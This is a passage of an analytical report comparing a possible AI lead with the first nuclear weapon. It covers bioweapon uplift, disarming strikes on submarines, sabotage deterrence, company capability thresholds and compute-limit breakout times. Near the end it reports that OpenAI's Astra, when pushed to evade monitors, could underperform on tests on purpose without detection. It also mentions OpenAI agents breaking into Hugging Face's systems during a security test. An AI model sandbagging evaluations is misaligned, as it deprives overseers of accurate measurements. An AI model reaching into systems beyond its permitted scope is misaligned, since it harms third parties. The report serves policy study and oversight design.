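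### Groups without expertise and states with programmes

The same model can help some users much more than others. In the earlier example of a ten-step project, AI that raised a novice group's chance at each step from 50% to 80% would raise its chance of finishing from 0.1% to 11%. A state with trained staff might have a 95% chance of success on each attempt at a step and be able to try each step three times. It would already finish 99.9% of the time without AI, so even a perfect assistant could barely raise its chance of finishing. AI might still make the state's work faster or cheaper, or help it make something it could not make before.

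*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, supports this distinction. According to the review, specialists would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while people from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The review presents this as a judgement, since nearly all the laboratory evidence concerns novices.

Trained people without a weapons programme fall between novices and states, and they may be the first to cross a threshold. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of people using Claude for biological research that could have helped in developing weapons. According to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), all five involved scientists. Anthropic also thinks its later model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but judged it to be below the company's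 threshold for help with novel weapons, a judgement that trials of novices cannot test.

The comparison with the first nuclear weapon depends partly on who gains. The American bomb gave one state a power that its rivals lacked. If AI enabled many small groups to make biological weapons, every government would be less safe, but none would gain an advantage over the others. The change could be abrupt and terrible without creating the motive for war described in the bargaining models, in which a declining state attacks a rising one. It would also call for different controls. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports a policy analysis that recommends blocking lone attackers by cutting off information and materials, but concludes that other governments mostly have to deter a state programme. A nuclear-style inspectorate that checked only governments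 would miss lone attackers.

States may gain more from AI in cyber operations than in biology. Even a state with excellent hackers has a limited number of them, and a model that can work on thousands of systems at once removes part of that limit. The American government already had some of the world's best hackers, but it has still acted as if the models were valuable. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage, to work on offensive cyber operations. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Neither decision shows how much the models add to what the government's hackers could already do.

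## Expert assessments: would an AI lead be decisive?

An AI capability would matter as much as the first nuclear weapon did only if it let a state do something that its rivals could neither match nor deter. In 1945 no other country could respond to an American nuclear attack with one of its own. Nine states have nuclear weapons now, so the importance of an AI lead depends largely on whether it could take away their ability to retaliate.

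*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals without disabling their nuclear weapons, for example by wrecking their power grids and water systems in a sudden cyberattack. With a "strategic monopoly", it could make their nuclear weapons useless as well. The paper argues that superintelligence might give a state either advantage because it would speed up every kind of military research at once. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times as fast overall, a decade of AI development would take a year.

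Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for the United States were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. A state with subnuclear dominance could therefore win many wars in third countries but still could not safely invade a nuclear power.

On the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, make a similar argument from economics. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together are about 1,000 times as rich as North Korea, but neither advantage has made the weaker state give way on what it cares about most. A country without nuclear weapons lacks the protection they give Russia and North Korea, and a rival's dominance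 in non-nuclear power might be as dangerous to it as a rival's first bomb.

### The price of a disarming strike

To gain a strategic monopoly, a state would need to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. According to Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, the attacker must stop the rival from launching as soon as it detects the attack, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome its own leaders' moral reluctance. Pimpale thinks that cost, not physics, has made this impossible so far, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, but only for the state with the AI lead.

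Pimpale illustrates the effect with an interceptor that costs $10 million and a missile that costs $1 million. At those prices, the state building missiles wins any spending race. If AI cut the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000, the state building interceptors would win. But Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold cut, which would make the two prices equal. The state building missiles could then regain the advantage with decoys, which Winter-Levy says are often much cheaper than interceptors.

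Even a tenfold cut in costs looks difficult. Pimpale examines the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development, 21% to 22% on administration and sales, and the remaining 31% to 51% on building and launching rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, building and launching would also have to become roughly 70% to 80% cheaper. But Pimpale argues that part of this cost is research too, since a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand.

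### Finding the submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of most arsenals to destroy. One can stay submerged for months and may carry as many as 200 warheads.

The attacker first has to find the submarine somewhere in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. But a moving submarine can leave a faint wake that radar satellites can see in some conditions, and its steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field. Pimpale adds that satellites with lasers could find submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Navies can make submarines quieter, and captains can probably reduce the other signals by going slower and deeper.

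Next, the attacker has to tell the submarine apart from everything else in the sea. AI seems most useful here, because it could combine weak signals that human analysts would miss from thousands of sensors. The owner can respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Lalwani cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI could also help the hiding side design better deceptions.

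The attacker then has to track what it has found. Pimpale expects satellites to reveal the submarines' positions only for a while and thinks underwater drones would then have to follow them. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that they could. The drones would have to be quiet and stay at sea for long periods, but they are small, carry little power and cannot easily send messages through water. Covering enough of the ocean would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as in AI. Russian and Chinese submarines also tend to stay near home, where their navies can look for the drones and remove them.

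Finally, the attacker has to hit the submarine before it moves away. Pimpale notes that a missile fired on a low path from another submarine could travel 2,000 km in ten minutes. In that time, a target moving at 20 km an hour could reach any point in a circle of about 35 square kilometres. If the drone lost contact an hour before impact, the circle would cover more than 1,250 square kilometres.

All this has to work against every submarine at once. If a rival has ten at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each, it has only a 35% chance of destroying them all. At 99% for each, the chance rises to 90%. As with the ten-step projects described earlier, a modest improvement in tracking could therefore make success much more likely. Even then, at least one submarine would survive about one time in ten. The calculation assumes that the ten outcomes are independent, but a single event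 might affect all of them, such as the attacker breaking the submarines' code or being fooled by a good decoy.

Nobody could test such an attack in advance. The United States knew its plutonium bomb worked because it had exploded one in New Mexico, but a navy can't rehearse sinking another country's entire submarine fleet. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think this would weigh heavily on any president whose advisers said an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Destroying the enemy's leadership might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case that happens, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to pass on the order to fire if its leaders were dead.

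Leaders also disagree about how complete a strike would need to be. Many academics hold that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, since the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could add a great deal of strategic value well before it made a perfect strike possible, and the value would grow gradually.

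The US Navy set a partial precedent from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Its tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike, and the Soviet Union eventually adapted. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

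That forecast might not survive a large acceleration in science. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask, in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, what would happen if AI made undersea sensing improve ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier rate. The last of twelve new American missile submarines would not yet have made its first patrol, but sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and the paper reports no confirmed breakthrough in the superconducting materials that might make much better magnetic sensors practical.

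### Sabotage as a deterrent

In the bargaining models, a state that expects its rival to gain a strategic monopoly has a motive to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such an attack can keep the peace. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each power holds back from trying to dominate the others because it expects them to wreck the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious actions a state could take against a rival. It would begin by spying on the rival's AI developers. It might then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. These actions would be hard to defend against. They estimate that an underground data centre would take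 three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the dangerous AI is finished. In that respect MAIM is more like the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants, and it raises the same problem of deciding how close a rival can get before a state should act. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on inspections so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot. They also see an advantage in how easily covert sabotage can be hidden, since training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. But a developer that blames bad luck for a failed run will try again, so hidden sabotage would delay it without deterring it.

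Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that sabotage could hold AI back for long, because better algorithms and chips, which are developed in many places, will eventually let developers surpass today's most capable models without giant data centres. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only early, since a state with a large lead will already have trained the AI that matters.

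The threat's credibility also depends on how suddenly AI advances. Pruet and colleagues argue, consistent with the bargaining models, that a country permanently behind in AI has a strong reason to attack only if the leader is about to gain a decisive advantage quickly. MAIM therefore depends on a sudden jump in AI capability, or at least on governments believing in one.

### How long AI leads last

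The American nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. In AI, the easiest lead to measure is that of the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, over the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Epoch AI makes similar estimates with its capabilities index and has measured cyber ability separately. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 public and private benchmarks.

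| Lead | Months |
|---|---|
| American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949 | 49 |
| Best closed model over China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 |
| Best closed model over Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 (Raschka) | 6 |
| Closed over open models, earlier average (Epoch AI) | 3 |
| Closed over open models, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 |
| Closed over open models in cyber capability, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 |
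| Closed over open models, public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 |
| Closed over open models, private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 |

The lead looks longer on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers can tune their models to the questions in public ones. The lead also depends on single releases. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, it scored 55 on one widely used index (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. If Anthropic had released that model a few weeks later, Kimi would have led the index.

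These figures could understate the lead that matters to governments. Companies use their strongest models internally before selling them, and Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. If a company's private model is six months ahead of its public one, a rival that trails the public model by three months is nine months behind the private one. But the rival may also have private models, so the true gap between two countries could be larger or smaller than the public one.

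Computing power can widen the gap even when both sides have the same model. A state with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of it to look for security flaws or do research. If the exponent on effort in the growth equation for AI research is 0.5, ten times the effort makes software improve about three times as fast. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI output of a given quality each country can produce, and how quickly its government could redirect that capacity in an emergency.

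Automated research would also make each month of lead worth more. If it made AI improve ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace. Progress would have to be about 16 times as fast for a three-month lead to equal the 49 months of the nuclear monopoly. Even then, equal months of progress may not bring equal military power.

Theft is another way a lead can shrink. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, while keeping out the best-equipped state hackers requires the fifth. A rival that steals a finished model catches up at once if it has the chips to run the model. A rival can also narrow the gap through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one.

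They also question whether any single level of AI would be decisive. An AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but have little advantage over one at level 29. If so, the importance of a lead depends on the distance between the two programmes, and inspectors who examined only the leading one could not tell whether its lead was dangerous. A first nuclear bomb, by contrast, could destroy a city however close the rival was to building its own.

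A short lag offers little protection where an older model is good enough. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

### From software to military power

A lead in AI doesn't become a military lead until armed forces can use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think AI is unlikely to bring rapid military dominance. On their account, military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones, which take time to manufacture.

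Soldiers and officials also have to trust the new technology. Horowitz describes how Union generals in the American Civil War kept using muzzle-loading rifles even though better breech-loading ones were available. In a more recent survey, soldiers preferred air support from crewed aircraft even when drones had identical capabilities. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

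Slow adoption is a weaker objection when AI improves something a state already does. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. Better software could extract more intelligence from this material without new satellites or factories, and Winter-Levy points out that rivals might not notice. A network of underwater drones or space-based interceptors would take years to build, and rivals could see the work.

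Bureaucracy also slows the side that has to respond. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. Many of their countermeasures are simple, such as netting over roads to hide mobile launchers, but someone still has to order them in time. Some would protect an arsenal but make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Goldstein and Salib mention giving more people the authority to launch, or building systems that fire automatically.

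### What experts can know about it

Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders and economists, none of whom was confident of predicting how AI would change international security. The interviewees raised a wide range of concerns, but the interviews were not a poll and can't show what share of experts expects a decisive lead. Horowitz reviewed the arguments about AI and nuclear stability and found logical cases on both sides, but too little evidence to choose between them.

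Experts have badly underestimated the speed of AI progress before. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that AI would be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years, with answers ranging from about 15 to almost 85. Nine years later, Pimpale wrote that OpenAI had made discoveries in mathematics and physics. American intelligence similarly underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb.

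Expert judgement is more reliable on narrower questions. Pimpale, who used to evaluate AI models, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who work on national security, largely agree on what a disarming strike would require. They disagree mainly about how quickly AI could meet those requirements and whether rivals would adapt in time. Physicists can measure how far sound travels in seawater, and naval officers know how submarines hide, but neither group has special knowledge of how good AI will be in 2035, and AI researchers seldom know much about submarines.

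Modest disagreements on each point can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a large AI lead at 50%, the chance that it would expose a rival's forces before the rival adapted at 30%, and the chance that the leader would trust the result enough to use it at 20%. Multiplied together, these give a 3% chance of a decisive lead. An expert who instead estimates 80%, 60% and 50% gets 24%, eight times as much, and nobody has the data to show which expert is right.

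Governments may act before anyone knows whether an AI lead would be decisive. Pimpale expects that if major powers merely believe AI threatens their nuclear forces, they will build more weapons and prepare to launch them at the first warning. Horowitz thinks the danger from overconfidence is greatest soon after a military adopts a new technology, when its officers have seen what it can do but have little experience of how it fails.

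## Existing attempts to draw a line in AI capability

Nobody knows how large an AI lead would have to be to matter, but companies and lawmakers have set thresholds anyway. Their experience is the best evidence on whether an AI inspectorate could have something to measure. Nuclear inspectors can use a "significant quantity" of plutonium as a threshold because two governments that distrust each other can weigh the same metal and get the same answer. Few AI thresholds meet that standard so far.

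### Company thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer plans to strengthen its safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies that have set them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two of the nine, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on numerical test scores, but most do not.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if it lets a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs do work that, with AI no better than the best of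 2023, would have required recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Keeping the comparison at 2023 lets the company catch a large increase made in small steps.

Anthropic's line for automated research can be crossed in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress could double in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic explains the doubling with a hypothetical example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double speed would bring two normal years of progress, an 81-fold gain.

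Anthropic's line, a doubling in the speed of progress, is one of the most measurable any company has drawn, but it is still hard to apply. METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled in speed is right on the line, but its range extends well to either side, and dprkay's lower figure for Anthropic's own models would put the company below it. METR's figure also can't settle whether Anthropic has reached the line, because Anthropic uses a different baseline, the fastest progress over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

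OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. High capability is enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability is enough to open new ones. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or if it can complete the whole engineering process without people.

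OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets its High threshold for AI research at the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's most serious threshold is twice the old speed, compared with five times for OpenAI.

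Google DeepMind calls its lines critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough that severe additional harm is expected. A model reaches the first of two levels for AI research if it substantially accelerates AI progress compared with historical rates, though Google DeepMind gives no number for how large the acceleration must be. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost.

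In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find that such definitions are largely qualitative. A phrase like "meaningful uplift" identifies the right danger but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Some laws do include numbers, such as California's Senate Bill 53, which according to Jackson and colleagues defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But deaths and damage can be counted only after a disaster, so applying the definition beforehand still requires an estimate of how likely a given model is to cause one.

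Crossing a capability threshold also commits a company to less than it used to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now recommends to the whole industry some measures it used to promise to take on its own. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Whether that promise applies depends on the size of Anthropic's lead over its competitors, which neither Anthropic nor an inspector in its offices could measure directly.

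### How companies declare a crossing

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company made that decision the previous night, after several days of test results. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, the first time the company had declared this of any model. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

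Anthropic had made a similar precautionary decision in May 2025. It put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's lower weapons line, though it had not confirmed this.

OpenAI's wording is close to the IAEA's, which defines a significant quantity as the amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". Both definitions put the burden of proof on whoever claims the danger isn't there yet. But the IAEA fixed its number in advance and applies it to everyone, whereas OpenAI's staff judged their own model against a definition in words.

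That definition leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system without guidance. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public release's protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

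Irregular, an outside security company, also tested the model. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 problems involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest problems. OpenAI was probably right to be cautious, but someone with a stricter definition of "many" and "hardened" could have concluded from the same results that Astra had not crossed the line.

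As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as having High capability in biology. The company compares the model with experts on four tests of laboratory knowledge. Astra refuses some questions, so OpenAI also calculates its score with every refusal counted as correct.

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
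| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished methods | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra scores below the threshold on the tacit knowledge test by one scoring method and above it by the other. Its true score is presumably between 63% and 90%, and training a model to refuse more questions widens that range without changing what the model knows. Two of the three tests that Astra passed may also have become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI is considering dropping them.

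The tests for Critical capability in biology are newer, and their thresholds are less certain. OpenAI set three of the four thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it admits that choosing a number was difficult. Astra fell short on all four. One of the older tests that these tests replaced was flawed in a different way, because some versions of the model had inferred from a variable's name that each question had only one right answer.

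The most recent declaration concerns automated research. In September OpenAI rated Astra below High for AI self-improvement, partly because it scored 78% on debugging real experiments, under the company's threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, 75 days after the previous card. This time the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High and its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, as below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI announced the new rating in a document, without anything like a nuclear test, and outsiders had to trust its account of mostly private evaluations.

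Companies have also moved their lines as models approached them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra neared the Critical level. In the breach, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Anthropic changed its thresholds three times between April and July 2026, twice for automated research and once for new weapons. In July it decided that it would not count as a crossing if overall progress stayed steady but would have slowed sharply without AI's help, because the trend might simply continue. Anthropic concedes that the line "has proven difficult to operationalize".

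A company that learns more about a danger ought to revise its definitions, so those changes don't show bad faith. Anthropic had already observed in March 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", which is close to what Horowitz and Kahn argue. But a treaty needs lines that the inspected parties can't redraw on their own.

### Limits on computing power

Lawmakers have preferred to draw the line by the amount of computation used to train a model. This is a single number that a developer can calculate before training starts, and outsiders can roughly check it from the number of chips and how long they ran.

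The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is not dangerous despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations. Regulators therefore use the threshold to start an inquiry, not to decide its outcome, roughly as nuclear inspectors use the significant quantity. California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

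The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, goes much further. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23. Governments would also have to register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and would restrict research that makes AI training more efficient.

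### How long a breakout would take

Suppose a government signs a treaty with a limit of 10^26 operations, hides 10,000 chips and decides to break the limit. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about what an H100 achieves in practice, so the cluster performs 4 × 10^18. It would reach the limit in 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

The number of operations is only a stand-in for what the model can do, and better algorithms reduce the number needed for the same result. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the same cluster will need about 96 days a year from now and 32 days the year after. Cunningham and colleagues list a more recent estimate that efficiency is improving tenfold a year. At that rate, the cluster would need 29 days after one year and three days after two.

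| Yearly gain in efficiency | Breakout now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 289 days | 193 days | 129 days |
| 3 times | 289 days | 96 days | 32 days |
| 10 times | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |

The slowest rate is Gundlach and others' figure for small-scale pretraining. It may be the most relevant if a treaty stopped large training runs everywhere. MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to slow the rate further. The tenfold rate is more plausible if legal development continues and the cheating government can copy the results of that work.

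These are the shortest possible times, achievable only if the chips never stop, the first attempt works, and the government already has the data and methods it needs. But the speed of the decline matters more to inspectors than the exact starting point. If they visited every suspicious site once every 90 days, they would have at least 200 days to react to a breakout that started today. With a threefold gain each year, they might have only six days to react to one that started next year, and a model started the year after could be finished before they arrived.

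### Why eight kilograms stays eight kilograms

The significant quantity is also a convention set on a continuous scale. Its critics want a lower number, but Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted by Moore, notes that the agency's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980, already had the uranium figures inspectors use today.

Those figures have lasted because a chain reaction needs as much metal now as it did then. The IAEA's figure for a first bomb is 8 kg of plutonium. The Natural Resources Defense Council estimates that an expert builder would need 3 kg for a 20-kiloton weapon and about 1 kg for a one-kiloton weapon. The lowest of these figures is about an eighth of the IAEA's, while a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would shift an AI limit by a factor of nine in two years. If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb fell at the same rate, 8 kg would become 2.7 kg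 after one year, 0.9 kg after two, and about 0.14 g after ten.

Better centrifuges have let states reach a significant quantity sooner, but inspectors who found the material still knew what it meant.

Unlike plutonium, an AI model can also deliberately underperform when it is measured. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, the model could do badly on tests on purpose without the monitors noticing. This isn't evidence that Astra does so by itself, but a government that wanted to pass an inspection could push its model in the same way.

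### Lowering the limit and revising it

One reply is to set the limit far below the dangerous level, as MIRI does. Suppose a capability worth preventing now takes 10^26 operations to train. For each limit, the table below shows how long 10,000 hidden chips would take to pass it, and how long it would be before an honest developer could legally reach that capability by staying just under the limit.

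| Limit | Hidden chips pass the limit in | Legal models become dangerous in (3 times a year) | Legal models become dangerous in (10 times a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 289 days | No time | No time |
| 10^25 | 29 days | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 10^24 | 3 days | 4.2 years | 2 years |

A lower limit therefore gives useful protection against honest developers for a few years, but by itself it does little to slow one that cheats. The hidden cluster breaks a limit of 10^24 on its third day, but today it still needs 289 days to reach the dangerous capability, the same as under a higher limit.

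Slowing a cheating government means reducing the number of chips it can hide. With 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, breakout would take about eight years at today's efficiency. If efficiency tripled each year, breakout would take about 320 days after two years, close to what 10,000 chips would need today. MIRI's much stricter rule sets the threshold for registering a cluster at 16 H100 chips, which would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. The rule works only if governments can find nearly all the chips, including those smuggled before the treaty. A government could also combine many small unregistered clusters, although training across them would be slower.

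Another reply is to lower the limit regularly so that it tracks the danger, but to do that an agency has to know how fast algorithms are improving. After two years, a limit that started at 10^26 should have fallen to about 4 × 10^25 if the yearly gain is 1.5 times, and to 10^24, more than 40 times lower, if it is ten times. The companies hold most of the data that would show which rate is right.

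Even an agency with perfect data could not keep lowering the limit forever. If training efficiency improved tenfold each year, the limit would fall from 10^26 operations to 10^23 in three years. Sixteen chips can perform 10^23 operations in six months, so the agency would be inspecting university laboratories and small businesses.

Moore also describes any change to the significant quantity as politically charged because of its cost. In the European Union, regulators may face pressure to raise the threshold. As companies buy more computing power, more ordinary models pass 10^25 operations, which gives regulators a reason to raise the threshold and concentrate on the strongest models. A regulator concerned with capability would need a lower threshold for dangerous small models and a higher one for harmless large models, so no single threshold would work.

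### Inspecting activities

Another approach is to regulate what developers do, regardless of what their models can do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An inspector could check whether a run was under way and whether the documents existed, but judging their quality would be much harder. OpenAI accepts that the documents can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

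Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The rule targets the point where automated research feeds back into itself. Inspectors would also have a definite date to check, since a company's records can show when its engineers first used a model. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside the companies, where they could see such records.

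The words "much stronger" still leave the problem of where to draw the line. A company could avoid the wait by giving its engineers a series of models, each only slightly stronger than the last. An agency could respond by comparing each model with the last one that went through a full wait, but it would still need a scale of strength that everyone accepted.

At the current pace of AI, a ninety-day wait is enough to interrupt about one step of progress. OpenAI published its cards for the two Astra models 75 days apart, and METR's time horizons were recently doubling every 89 days. If a rule bound only American companies, the wait could also use up their whole three-month public lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro. The rule therefore suits a group of rivals who can check on each other, and a company that adopted it alone would put itself at a disadvantage.

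In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would prohibit superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits. Listing traits is a sensible way to act before superintelligence exists, and it looks more like nuclear possession than a numerical threshold does, because it treats each trait as either present or absent. But most abilities come in degrees, and somebody has to test for each trait. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If so, enforcing it would mean withdrawing systems already in use.

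Casar later prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. People disagree about what that term covers, so the ban would have to define it, and Anthropic's repeated revisions suggest that a definition would be hard to write.

Activity rules are less vulnerable than compute thresholds to better algorithms, which reduce the compute a training run needs but don't change whether a model chose the experiments or whether a company waited 90 days. They are hard to verify, however, because the same chips and staff can do both permitted and forbidden work. Inspectors can sample the physical traces left by a centrifuge plant that enriches uranium beyond its declared level, but a data centre running forbidden research may look from outside like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore need access to the data centre's records and some way to know that the records were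 complete.

### Gains made after training

All these lines work worst when a finished model is improved. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further fine-tuning, longer runs or different supporting software could bring out abilities its testers didn't see. AISI saw such a gain when it tested a newer version of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic has tried to allow in advance for improvements to finished models. Its October 2024 policy required a new assessment once effective compute had risen fourfold or a finished model had accumulated six months of improvements, up from three. Anthropic also dropped its requirement for a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and its thresholds, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

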